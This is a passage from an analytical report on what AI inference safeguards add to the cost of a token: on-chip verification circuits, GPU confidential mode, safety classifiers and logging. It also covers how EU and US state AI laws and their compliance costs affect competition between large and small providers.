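Without the complex rules, the total is 42 to 82 person-years. Petrie and Aarne put the whole effort at $10 million to $100 million. Spread over a million chips, $100 million is $100 per chip, which is small for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but over 10,000 chips it is $10,000 each. The estimate excludes manufacturing the enclosures and the chipmakers' own redesign work.

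Verification takes effort because the check has to withstand people trying to defeat it, and because buyers have to trust that it contains no back door. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design, or buying three processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result. Three processors would triple the chip area needed, which is small for one, but someone would have to qualify three suppliers.

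An enclosure has to keep attackers out while letting heat escape, and a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Seals and cameras may be enough to reveal tampering. Preventing it requires sensors, a battery to run them when the power is off, and a way to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne's suggestions for destroying it include a burst of high voltage and a layer of material that burns through the circuits. The provider could then lose the whole accelerator to a false alarm.

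Sealed hardware is also hard to repair, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators to let the system keep working after a few have failed. If a manufacturer sealed 72 GPUs in one enclosure and kept four as spares, 5.6% of the GPUs would be idle at first, which is 11 times the share of silicon that the security blocks take up.

A thief who obtained the keys that sign licences could license any number of chips, and if every copy of the keys were lost, the chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends storing the keys in specialised hardware, keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring several parties to approve their use. Someone would have to run the licensing service for as long as the chips are in use, and it would need to be at least as reliable as the data centres that depend on it.

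Ansari cites an estimate that a system for verifying where chips are would cost less than $1 million over several years. It would measure how long signals take to travel between a chip and several dozen servers at known locations. Software on existing chips could do this, although stronger protection against tampering would need new hardware.

### How long new circuits would take

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. On-chip metering, security blocks and guarantee processors fall in the category that still requires research and development, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Software that checks a chip's location is closer to use. Limits on the speed of links between chips are speculative, as are systems that require several governments to approve a large training run before it starts.

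The published timelines are all estimates, and they cover different stages:

| Approach | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence, proof of concept | 3 months | Petrie |
| Firmware licence, robust version | 6 months | Petrie |
| Guarantee system added to existing hardware, if that proves straightforward | 2 to 4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Guarantee circuits inside new accelerators, including replacement of older chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
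| On-chip metering, including wide deployment | 5.5 to 8 years | Ansari |

Petrie and Aarne's longer estimate is the sum of one to four years for changing the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old. The metering estimate, which Ansari takes from earlier work, is 18 months to four years for development plus another four years for deployment. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, they would finish sometime in the first half of the 2030s by either estimate. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research therefore can't wait until governments have decided which checks they want.

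These checks could take longer to cover inference. Petrie and Aarne count an old chip as displaced when it is no longer useful for developing the most advanced models, but a provider can keep serving models on it for years afterwards. Unless the chip gets a firmware update, it will run without any of these checks.

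## What the safeguards add to the price of a token

A safeguard that slows a machine makes every token more expensive, because the machine costs the same per hour but produces fewer tokens. In the two budgets at the end of this section, logging, confidential mode and classifiers add about 7% to the computing cost of a large provider with well-tuned software and roughly double that of a small provider on standard software. If the small provider also had to spend $2 million a year on compliance, that alone would be about 21 times its original computing cost.

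### From lost throughput to cost per token

The conversion starts from a simple ratio:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

If throughput falls by a share *x*, the cost per token rises by 1/(1 − *x*) − 1. For small losses the two percentages are nearly equal, but they move apart quickly, as some of the confidential-mode results from earlier sections show:

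| Test | Throughput lost | Added hardware cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Four B200s, tuned software | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software, high load | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| One B300, mixture-of-experts model, standard vLLM | 25% | 33% |
| One B200, small model, standard SGLang | 38.9% | 64% |
| One B300, one request at a time, speculative decoding | 59% | 144% |

The formula slightly overstates the cost of electricity, because a GPU draws less power while it waits. In the 38.9% case, the provider needs 64% more GPUs but only 29% more GPU energy per token. This makes little difference to the total, because electricity is a small part of it. Figures for the B200 from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, imply a total cost of about $1.73 per chip-hour and a power draw of about 1.7 kilowatts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for about 14 cents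 of that cost.

A promise about speed matters much more. The same benchmark, which runs the model DeepSeek R1, shows how expensive fast replies are:

| Speed for each user | Tokens per second per B200 | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 4,852 | $0.099 |
| 89 tokens/s | 1,461 | $0.329 |
| 128 tokens/s | 1,051 | $0.457 |

Between the first two rows, each 1% increase in speed reduces throughput by about 2%. Suppose confidential mode makes every step 5.7% longer and the provider has promised 50 tokens a second. To keep that promise, the provider has to use batches small enough to run 5.7% faster than promised in normal mode, which reduces throughput by about 11%. Confidential mode then reduces the remaining throughput by another 5.4%. The combined loss is about 16%, so the provider needs 19% more hardware instead of 5.7%. This is a rough estimate from two points on a curve,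 but it shows why measuring the loss at a fixed number of users can understate it for a provider with a strict speed target.

### When losses add, multiply or overlap

Delays in the same decode step add up. If a step takes 20 milliseconds and two safeguards each make the GPU wait another 2 milliseconds, the step takes 24 milliseconds and the cost per token rises by 20%. Asad and Grunseid treat confidential mode's two overheads, slower commands and encrypted traffic between GPUs, as additive.

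A classifier and an enclave multiply. The classifier reads the same private text as the main model, so it has to run in an enclave too, and the enclave slows it down as well. If the classifier adds a share *c* to the computation, the cost per token becomes:

(1 + *c*)/(1 − *x*) times the original

With *c* at 1% and *x* at 5.4%, the cost rises by 6.8%, almost the same as the sum of the two separate cost increases. With *c* at 23.7% and *x* at 38.9%, the cost rises by 102%, whereas the separate increases add up to 87%.

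Other delays overlap, as when logs are written during tool calls, so only one of them, or neither, adds to the provider's costs. Confidential mode also leaves a GPU running standard software idle at times, and a guard model could do some of its work then, although its own transfers would compete for the same slow link.

Spare capacity can absorb a loss of throughput at no extra cost. If a provider's only server is 60% busy at peak and confidential mode takes away 38.9% of its throughput, the server becomes 98% busy. The provider pays nothing extra, although queues will be long at peak hours. If the server had been 62% busy, the provider would need a second one, and its bill would double. A provider with thousands of servers can buy a few more at a time, so its spending follows the formula closely.

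Losses hidden by idle time still cost the provider money if it could have sold that time or needed it as a reserve for failures. They cost more when GPUs are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that clusters are hard to rent.

### What cloud companies charge for confidential mode

Customers who rent GPUs may pay a higher hourly price and also get lower throughput. If the hourly price rises by a fraction *p* and throughput falls by a fraction *x*, the cost per token is multiplied by (1 + *p*)/(1 − *x*).

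Google charges a premium. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists separate surcharges for each processor core, each gibibyte of memory and each GPU. For a machine with one H100, 26 virtual cores and 234 GB of memory, rented under Google's "flex-start" plan, they come to:

26 × $0.00119 + 234 × $0.000104 + $0.457 ≈ $0.51 an hour

Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* listed that machine's ordinary price as $4.79 an hour in September 2026, so the premium was 10.7%. Google had scheduled new prices for November.

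Nearly nine-tenths of the surcharge is for the GPU, and some of that may be a software licence fee. Google's on-demand surcharge for an H100 is $0.98 an hour, close to the $1 per GPU-hour that NVIDIA lists for its AI Enterprise software in public clouds. Google doesn't say whether the H100 surcharge includes an NVIDIA licence fee, but its *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* states that the extra fees for the RTX Pro 6000 machine do.

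Google also rents out confidential H100s only as spot machines, which it can take back, or under flex-start, which limits each machine to seven days. Customers can't reserve them. A provider that serves users around the clock would have to keep replacing its machines, and each replacement takes time to start and load the model.

Azure seems to charge no premium for confidential machines. The price tracker CloudPrice lists the confidential machine (*Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*) and the ordinary one (*Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5*) at the same $6.98 an hour in East US 2. Both have one H100 with 94 GB of memory, 40 cores and 320 GiB of system memory, which matches the specification in Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series*. The confidential machine is limited to 30,000 disk operations a second, compared with 100,000 for the ordinary one. It also lacks Azure's accelerated networking and is available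 in only four regions, compared with 28.

Researchers have measured the slowdown on H100s from both companies, so the premium and the slowdown can be combined:

| Rented H100 | Price premium | Throughput lost | Added cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 10.7% | 15.0% to 17.5% | 30% to 34% |
| Azure | None | 4.4% to 7.5% | 5% to 8% |

The slowdowns come from different models and software, so they don't show that Azure's machines are faster. At Google, the slowdown adds more to the cost than the surcharge does. A customer pays the surcharge for every hour of the rental, but the slowdown matters only when the machine is busy.

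Comparing one company's price for a confidential machine with another's price for an ordinary machine would be misleading. Phala, where Yin and Wang work, advertises a confidential B200 at $3.80 an hour with a 24-hour minimum. Google's ordinary flex-start price for a server with eight B200s works out at $8.06 an hour per GPU. The gap comes from differences in the two companies' pricing, since confidential mode doesn't halve the cost of a GPU.

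### Serving a small model without a GPU

A customer who wants an enclave could also run the model on a CPU instead of a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested this at ETH Zurich, with funding and hardware from Intel. They ran Llama 2, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on servers with recent Intel processors, whose AMX circuits speed up matrix multiplication. Even without an enclave, speed depended heavily on the software. vLLM was 50% slower than Intel's own extension to PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and Hugging Face's software was 100% slower.

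Intel offers two kinds of enclave, TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and SGX, which protects a single program. SGX reduced throughput by 4.8% to 6.2% compared with a bare machine. This was a little less than the reduction with TDX, because SGX doesn't need a virtual machine. TDX is much easier to use, but the customer has to trust an entire operating system.

These modest losses apply to models that fit in one processor's memory. When the researchers used both processors in a server, the TDX overhead rose to between 12% and 24%, and the SGX overhead reached 230%. Data moving between the processors has to be encrypted, and the enclave software often places data in the wrong processor's memory. The largest model needed both processors and took longer than the target of 200 milliseconds per token, which the researchers take as typical reading speed.

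For the 7-billion-weight model, they also compared the cost of a million tokens in a TDX enclave and on an H100 in confidential mode, which reduced the GPU's throughput by 4% to 8%. They used Google's spot prices and requests with 128 input tokens and 128 output tokens. For small batches, the GPU was up to twice as expensive per token, because its hourly price is high and a few short requests leave most of it idle. This disadvantage shrank as the batch grew and was gone at 128 requests.

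Longer prompts had a similar effect. With four requests in a batch, doubling the prompt length turned the CPU's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage. GPUs process prompts far faster, so a CPU is a poor choice for an agent that repeatedly reprocesses a long conversation, or for a guard model that mostly processes input.

The processor makes sense for a user such as a clinic that runs a small model for a few staff and sends it short questions. An older Intel processor might reduce the cost further. Chrapek and colleagues found that it rents for almost half as much as the newer one and performs up to 40% worse, so even in the worst case a token would cost about a sixth less. The processor is also more secure in one respect, because Intel's enclaves encrypt their memory and the H100 does not. But spot prices change often, and a provider with hundreds of simultaneous users would be well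 past the point where the GPU becomes cheaper.

### Fixed costs

If engineering, audits and other costs that don't depend on traffic come to *F* dollars a year and the provider serves *Q* tokens a year, they add *F*/*Q* to the cost of each token. With an invented *F* of $2 million:

| Tokens served per year | Fixed cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | $0.002 |
| 10¹⁴ | $0.02 |
| 10¹³ | $0.20 |
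| 10¹² | $2.00 |

A provider serving 10¹² tokens a year needs very little hardware. It serves an average of about 32,000 tokens a second, which three B200s could produce with an 8-billion-weight model.

Both *F* and *Q* are illustrative, and *F* probably differs between providers. A large provider has more models and data centres to cover, while a small one can buy a finished logging system or use an open guard model. But *F* probably varies much less than *Q*, which can differ between providers by a factor of a thousand.

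A provider can make the cost of anchoring a log fixed by anchoring at set intervals instead of after a set number of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated that each anchor costs about 0.23 cents on the cheaper blockchain network they priced. If the small provider's agents make one tool call for every 500 tokens, anchoring every 100 entries would cost it about $46,000 a year. Anchoring once a minute would cost about $1,200 a year, however many entries each anchor covers.

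### A budget for a large provider and a small one

The large provider in this example owns its B200s and serves a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights on tuned software, eight GPUs to a server. The small provider rents B200s and serves an 8-billion-weight model on standard SGLang. Asad and Grunseid measured both setups in normal and confidential mode. The other inputs are less certain:

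| Input | Large provider | Small provider | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply tokens per year | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | Assumed |
| Cost per GPU-hour | $1.73 | $3.80 | SemiAnalysis's estimate; Phala's listed price |
| Throughput, normal mode | 6,042 tokens/s on eight GPUs | 11,137 tokens/s on one GPU | Measured |
| Throughput, confidential mode | 5,717 tokens/s | 6,805 tokens/s | Measured |
| Computation added by classifiers | 1% | 23.7% | Anthropic's estimates for its own models |
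| Log kept for six months | 5 MB per million tokens | 5 MB per million tokens | Calculated, with an assumed rate of tool calls |
| Storage price | $0.10 per GB per month | $0.10 per GB per month | Assumed |
| Fixed costs per year | $2 million | $2 million | Assumed |

The budget also assumes that Phala's price would be the same without confidential mode, that the machines run at the tested load all year, and that each provider anchors its log once a minute. All costs are per million reply tokens:

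| Item | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Computing without safeguards | $0.636 | $0.095 |
| Added by confidential mode | $0.036 | $0.060 |
| Added by classifiers | $0.007 | $0.037 |
| Added by logging | $0.003 | $0.004 |
| Added by fixed costs | $0.002 | $2.000 |
| Total added | $0.048 | $2.101 |

The small provider's computing is cheaper only because its model is so much smaller. (SemiAnalysis's prices for DeepSeek R1 aren't comparable with either column, because they seem to count prompt tokens as well as replies.)

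Confidential mode makes up three-quarters of what the large provider adds to the price. The measured 5.4% loss is subject to run-to-run noise, so confidential mode could add anywhere from 2 to 5 cents. Fixed costs would add more than confidential mode only if they exceeded $36 million a year. Logging adds little even with a generous storage price, and would still add only about 4 cents if the provider kept full agent traces, which take up 14 times as much space.

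For the small provider, fixed costs are 95% of the total, and they would remain the largest item unless they fell below about $60,000 a year. Excluding fixed costs, the safeguards add 10 cents to a computing cost of 9.5 cents. The provider would have to rent six whole GPUs instead of three. The classifier figure is the weakest input because it describes one of Anthropic's small models guarding a larger one. A guard model with 4 billion weights would be half the size of this provider's main model and might add more than 23.7%, while a probe would add almost nothing once built.

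Neither budget includes on-chip checks, which providers can't yet buy. In the earlier example, a design cost of $100 million spread over a million chips would add $100 to the price of each chip. Over five years, that would come to about a fifth of a cent per hour, or 0.1% of the large provider's hourly cost.

The same engineering work is worth far more to the large provider than to the small one. If the small provider installed the patches for confidential mode and cut its loss from 38.9% to 1%, it would save about $73,000 a year, which may not pay for one engineer. For the large provider, one percentage point of throughput is worth about $7 million a year.

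## How the costs affect competition under regulation

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require providers to run inference in enclaves or on chips with built-in checks. The EU will require logs for some uses from December 2027, but logs cost little. Most of the expense of complying with these laws is legal work and documentation, which costs about the same however many tokens a provider serves. That gives large companies an advantage unless the law exempts small ones. The state laws mostly exempt small companies, but the EU's logging rules don't.

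### What the EU requires

The AI Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a label that depends on a system's purpose, not the size of the company. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the areas covered, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, law enforcement and migration. Safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, are also high-risk. A two-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore has the same logging duty as a multinational. A general chat service has no such duty unless its provider intends it for one of these uses.

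The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help companies notice risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. That log must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The article does not require a hash chain, an outside anchor or a full transcript. An ordinary text log could satisfy its wording, although the technical standards are unfinished and might require more.

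Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If an employer uses a hiring tool that calls another company's model, the employer, the tool's vendor and the model's provider may each hold part of the record, and neither article requires any of them to combine the parts.

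Storing logs for six months costs about $3 a year for a service that writes a billion tokens a year, using the log size and storage price from the earlier budgets. Showing that the right logs exist takes more work. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-market companies have retention policies, but they often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

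These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for product safety components. Its stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The same regulation favours companies already in the market. If a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A newcomer with an identical product has to comply from its first sale. For products built on language models, the advantage may be short-lived, because replacing the model could count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030,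 even if their design hasn't changed.

Small companies get easier paperwork but no exemption from logging. All small and medium-sized enterprises can now use a simplified quality management system, previously open only to the very smallest. White & Case notes that this option leaves many substantive requirements in place. "Small mid-caps", the next size up, face the lower of two possible maximum fines. In a separate proposal, the Commission suggested defining small mid-caps as companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover, and three parliamentary committees preferred 1,000 employees and €200 million, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament committees endorse proposals for simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). Both turnover limits are far below the $500 million threshold for the heaviest duties in the US state laws.

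The EU rule that comes closest to requiring safety classifiers is a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. The last two don't add to the cost of inference, so the ban doesn't require an extra model pass. But the safeguards must work and match the state of the art, and the ban has no size threshold, so a small image service may have to run or buy a filter.

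### What US law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They regulate companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company that only serves models trained by others is not a frontier developer, however many tokens it sells. The status of a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is less certain, because New York counts the original training and the fine-tuning towards the threshold.

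The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and normally send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months. They also have to pay a share of the regulator's running costs. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic report on each new model, and both groups have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An earlier version of the law defined large developers by computing power and set fines ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

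California's law also reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In Illinois, large developers must also arrange a yearly audit by an independent third party from January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks compliance with the law, which is different from re-running a sample of the model's replies.

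These laws can still affect inference indirectly. New York requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, and a developer could use enclaves to protect them. The state can also fine a large developer for not following its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to run a classifier on every reply, it becomes legally obliged to do so, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

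The main federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, comes closer to an on-chip check because it would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. That would help catch smugglers, but it wouldn't check what the chips compute.

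The technical and legal costs therefore have quite different legal bases:

| Safeguard or duty | Legal position in December 2026 | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | Required in the EU for high-risk systems from December 2027 | With use, but very little |
| Safety classifier | One option under the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes; binding in New York if a large developer's framework promises it | With use; from about 1% to over 20% of computing |
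| Confidential mode | Not required | With use; depends heavily on the software |
| On-chip check | Not required for inference | With the number of chips |
| Documentation, evaluations and audits | Required in the EU for high-risk systems, and in the three states mainly for large developers | Mostly fixed |

### Estimates of the legal and documentary cost

Published estimates mostly concern the last row of the table, and they differ widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that technical documentation for one high-risk system would cost about €20,000 to €30,000. It estimated that a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product, would cost about €330,000. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) quotes these estimates.

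ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* reports that Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, counted a quality management system in his estimate of the EU AI Act's cost. European Commission staff called that misleading because most companies that make AI systems already have one. Each side could be right about different companies. A medical-device maker with a system in place would pay only for the documentation, whereas a start-up without one would pay 12 to 18 times as much. Mueller and the Commission also disagreed about what share of AI systems would count as high-risk. That share affects the total cost for Europe but not the cost to each company covered.

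A later study of small companies, *The AI Act: help or hindrance for SMEs?*, shows how much cost estimates depend on the method. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's summary, calculating one model company's costs as a proportion of the market value of its AI gave about €4 million. Adding up the costs of software development and compliance work gave €301,200, less than a tenth as much. Help from public innovation hubs and testing facilities would reduce the lower figure to €229,444.

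The Future Society, a non-profit, estimated the cost for developers of general-purpose models. Its 2023 memo covers a draft of the Act by the European Parliament, which was stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it allows €362,500 for five extra staff to evaluate the model for three months, €101,162 for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. Evaluations of larger models take longer:

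| Training computation | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

These figures show how strongly fixed costs favour larger developers. Between the first and last rows, investment rises 33-fold but the compliance cost less than doubles, so compliance cost as a share of investment is 19 times as high for the smaller developer. The Future Society nevertheless calls these costs negligible and recommends stricter rules.

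The top figure of 1.34% may also be too low for a small developer. The memo assumes that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, a number it derives from OpenAI's accounts. A company that spent €5 million on staff and trained the same 10²⁴-operation model would have invested a total of about €24 million, and compliance would cost 3.4% of that. A company that serves an open model has made no such investment. If it sold a high-risk system and had €2 million in annual revenue, the €301,200 estimate would equal 15% of that revenue.

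### Where small providers lose ground, and what helps them

The $2 million a year in fixed costs assumed in the earlier budgets would be 0.4% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 40% for one with $5 million. The state laws spare the smaller developer most of that expense. A developer that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on all the extra duties at once, but at 0.4% of revenue, the added cost is probably too small to discourage growth.

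Skill at tuning software would matter more if customers or lawmakers insisted on confidential mode. A gap as wide as the one in the earlier tests, between a 1% and a 39% loss, does more damage than an equally large cost that all providers share, as a standard model of competition shows. In the version that Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses, rival firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. With two firms, the first one's output is proportional to:

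2 − γ − 2*c*₁ + γ*c*₂

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two firms' costs per unit, as a fraction of the highest price any customer would pay. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the products are. A firm's profit before fixed costs is proportional to the square of its output.

Suppose two providers start with a cost of 0.2 each and sell nearly identical services, with γ at 0.9. These inputs are invented, and computing is the only cost per unit. A 1% loss of throughput raises that cost by 1%, and a 39% loss raises it by 64%:

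| Throughput lost | First provider's profit | Second provider's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both lose 1% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| Both lose 39% | −29% | −29% |
| First loses 1%, second loses 39% | +27% | −49% |

The well-tuned provider is better off than before the safeguard existed, because its rival's higher costs raise the market price and bring it more customers. Real providers also pay for staff, support and marketing, so the effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

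Shared software can close the gap between large and small providers. The companies that found the main fixes for confidential mode sell confidential computing, so they gain when enclaves run faster on everyone's machines. Once the maintainers of vLLM and SGLang adopt the fixes, any provider that updates its software gets them. Until then, a large provider can pay its own engineers to fix the slowdown, and it has no commercial reason to share the result.

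Dependence on chipmakers is harder to fix. A law requiring enclaves for GPU inference would give more power to the few companies whose chips support them, above all Nvidia. A provider using Google's TPUs might be unable to comply. Attestation relies on an Nvidia service, so Nvidia could charge providers even after selling them the chips. A fee of $1 per GPU-hour, the same as for Nvidia's enterprise software, would raise hourly costs in the earlier budget by 26% for the small provider and 58% for the large one. The largest buyers, unlike small ones, can negotiate lower fees or design their own chips. For small models and short prompts, providers could use ordinary processors with enclaves instead.

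Providers with older hardware face a similar problem. A provider still using Nvidia's A100, which lacks confidential mode, would have to replace its GPUs or rent new ones. Such a provider may be able to offer low prices because it paid for its hardware years ago. On-chip checks could instead favor companies with older hardware. Chips with the new circuits would take until the 2030s to displace today's chips, and if the law exempted chips already in use, companies with large stocks of unrestricted chips would gain.

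Small providers can also buy compliance from a cloud company. If a cloud company spent $2 million on logging, attestation and audits and spread that over 1,000 customers, each would pay $2,000. This makes compliance easier for small providers but strengthens the cloud companies, which are few and large.

Some customers want confidentiality whether or not a law requires it. A hospital might pay more to use a small provider with an enclave than a larger one without. For that provider, confidential mode is part of the product, and its cost is an ordinary expense, like that of a faster GPU. A legal requirement would bring in more customers, but the provider would lose its advantage because competitors would have to offer confidential mode too.

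### Different rules in different places

A provider can't escape these laws just by moving its servers. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and the EU's high-risk rules cover systems sold on the EU market. A company that sells only elsewhere avoids the expense but gives up customers in both places.

How much uneven rules distort competition depends on whether a provider can apply a safeguard in just one region. A provider can keep logs or run a classifier only for European customers. A check built into a chip's circuits is present wherever the chip is used, so one large country's requirement could affect buyers everywhere unless the chipmaker produced two versions.

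*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. Because those laws share definitions and thresholds, a developer can probably reuse most of its documents and add mainly the Illinois audit. US and EU rules differ more, since the US rules start from the size of the developer and the EU rules from the use of the product.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) responds to the claim, made by some politicians and AI companies, that safety rules would make a country lose its lead over its rivals. It argues that such leads don't last, since the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This argument applies to countries competing over the best model, but much less to a small provider that sells tokens at a thin margin and can lose its customers within weeks.

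### What economic models add

In Tsoy's full model, one company provides a language model and several rival firms build products on it. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. The firms then negotiate their fees, choose their own safety investment and compete for customers. Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the firms and their customers keep some of the benefit. A legal minimum raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

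The model has only one provider, and its firms all start with the same costs, so it can't show whether a rule would favour large companies. It also treats safety as extra training data rather than slower inference. But it does show that a fee per token makes each firm produce less, whereas a flat subscription leaves output unchanged. Safeguard costs should work the same way. Classifiers and confidential mode add to the cost of each token, so they tend to raise prices. Audits and documentation are more like a flat fee, so they have less effect on prices at first and more on which companies can afford to stay in the market.

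A rule can also impose costs without making anyone much safer. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to reduce harm, knowing that regulators can punish only what someone can prove. In their model, the vendor makes the system exactly as auditable as the rules require. When switching vendors is expensive, customers monitor the system less, because evidence of a fault gives them little leverage. The vendor then does less to reduce harm.

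In a worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs, it falls only to 37%. Lower switching costs bring it to 27%, and independent audits then bring it to zero. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages aren't forecasts. If the model applies to logging, vendors will record only the legal minimum, so the wording of the technical standards matters. The model also suggests that easier switching between vendors would improve safety. Easier switching would probably help small vendors win customers too, but the model can't show this because it has only one vendor.

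Governments could subsidise computing to offset the cost of safeguards. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, analysed such subsidies in a theoretical market with one provider and two firms that adapt its model to their own products. The subsidies benefited consumers only when computing or data preparation was fairly cheap. When these were expensive, policies that promoted price competition worked better. The study didn't include safeguards, but if the result carried over, a subsidy would be least useful where safeguards had made computing expensive.

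### Evidence from the GDPR

The best-studied precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU firms with similar US ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud company. It estimates that the law led the EU firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing, and that it had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

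Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors and were more likely to have dropped small ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. These changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

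Small software makers seem to have suffered as well. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the market, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study mainly compares the store before and after the regulation, so other changes in the store could explain part of the drop.

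Like the GDPR, the EU's high-risk AI rules apply to small companies as well as large ones and leave customers unsure what will satisfy a regulator. An employer may well respond by choosing the best-known supplier, as many websites did under the GDPR. The comparison is much weaker for the US state laws, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue.

The comparison with the GDPR is also weaker for the technical costs. The GDPR made personal data more expensive to use, and data was central to the businesses in these studies, whereas logging is a minor expense for an AI provider. The GDPR also encourages companies to keep less personal data, while logging rules require them to keep more. A company whose logs contain users' conversations has to comply with both, which is more likely to require legal advice than extra storage.

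### Do the rules entrench large companies?

Those who think the costs fall harder on small companies can point to the GDPR studies, the head start for products already on the market, and estimates in which a small developer's share is 19 times a large one's. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, made a more general argument in his report on European competitiveness. According to EU Monitor's summary, he argued that EU regulation burdens small and mid-sized companies proportionally more than large ones.

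Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and in the US they mostly have. The small provider in the earlier budget trains no frontier models, so none of the three state laws applies to it. But a European start-up with a high-risk product and no quality management system still has to do most of the compliance work, although it gets simpler forms and perhaps public help.

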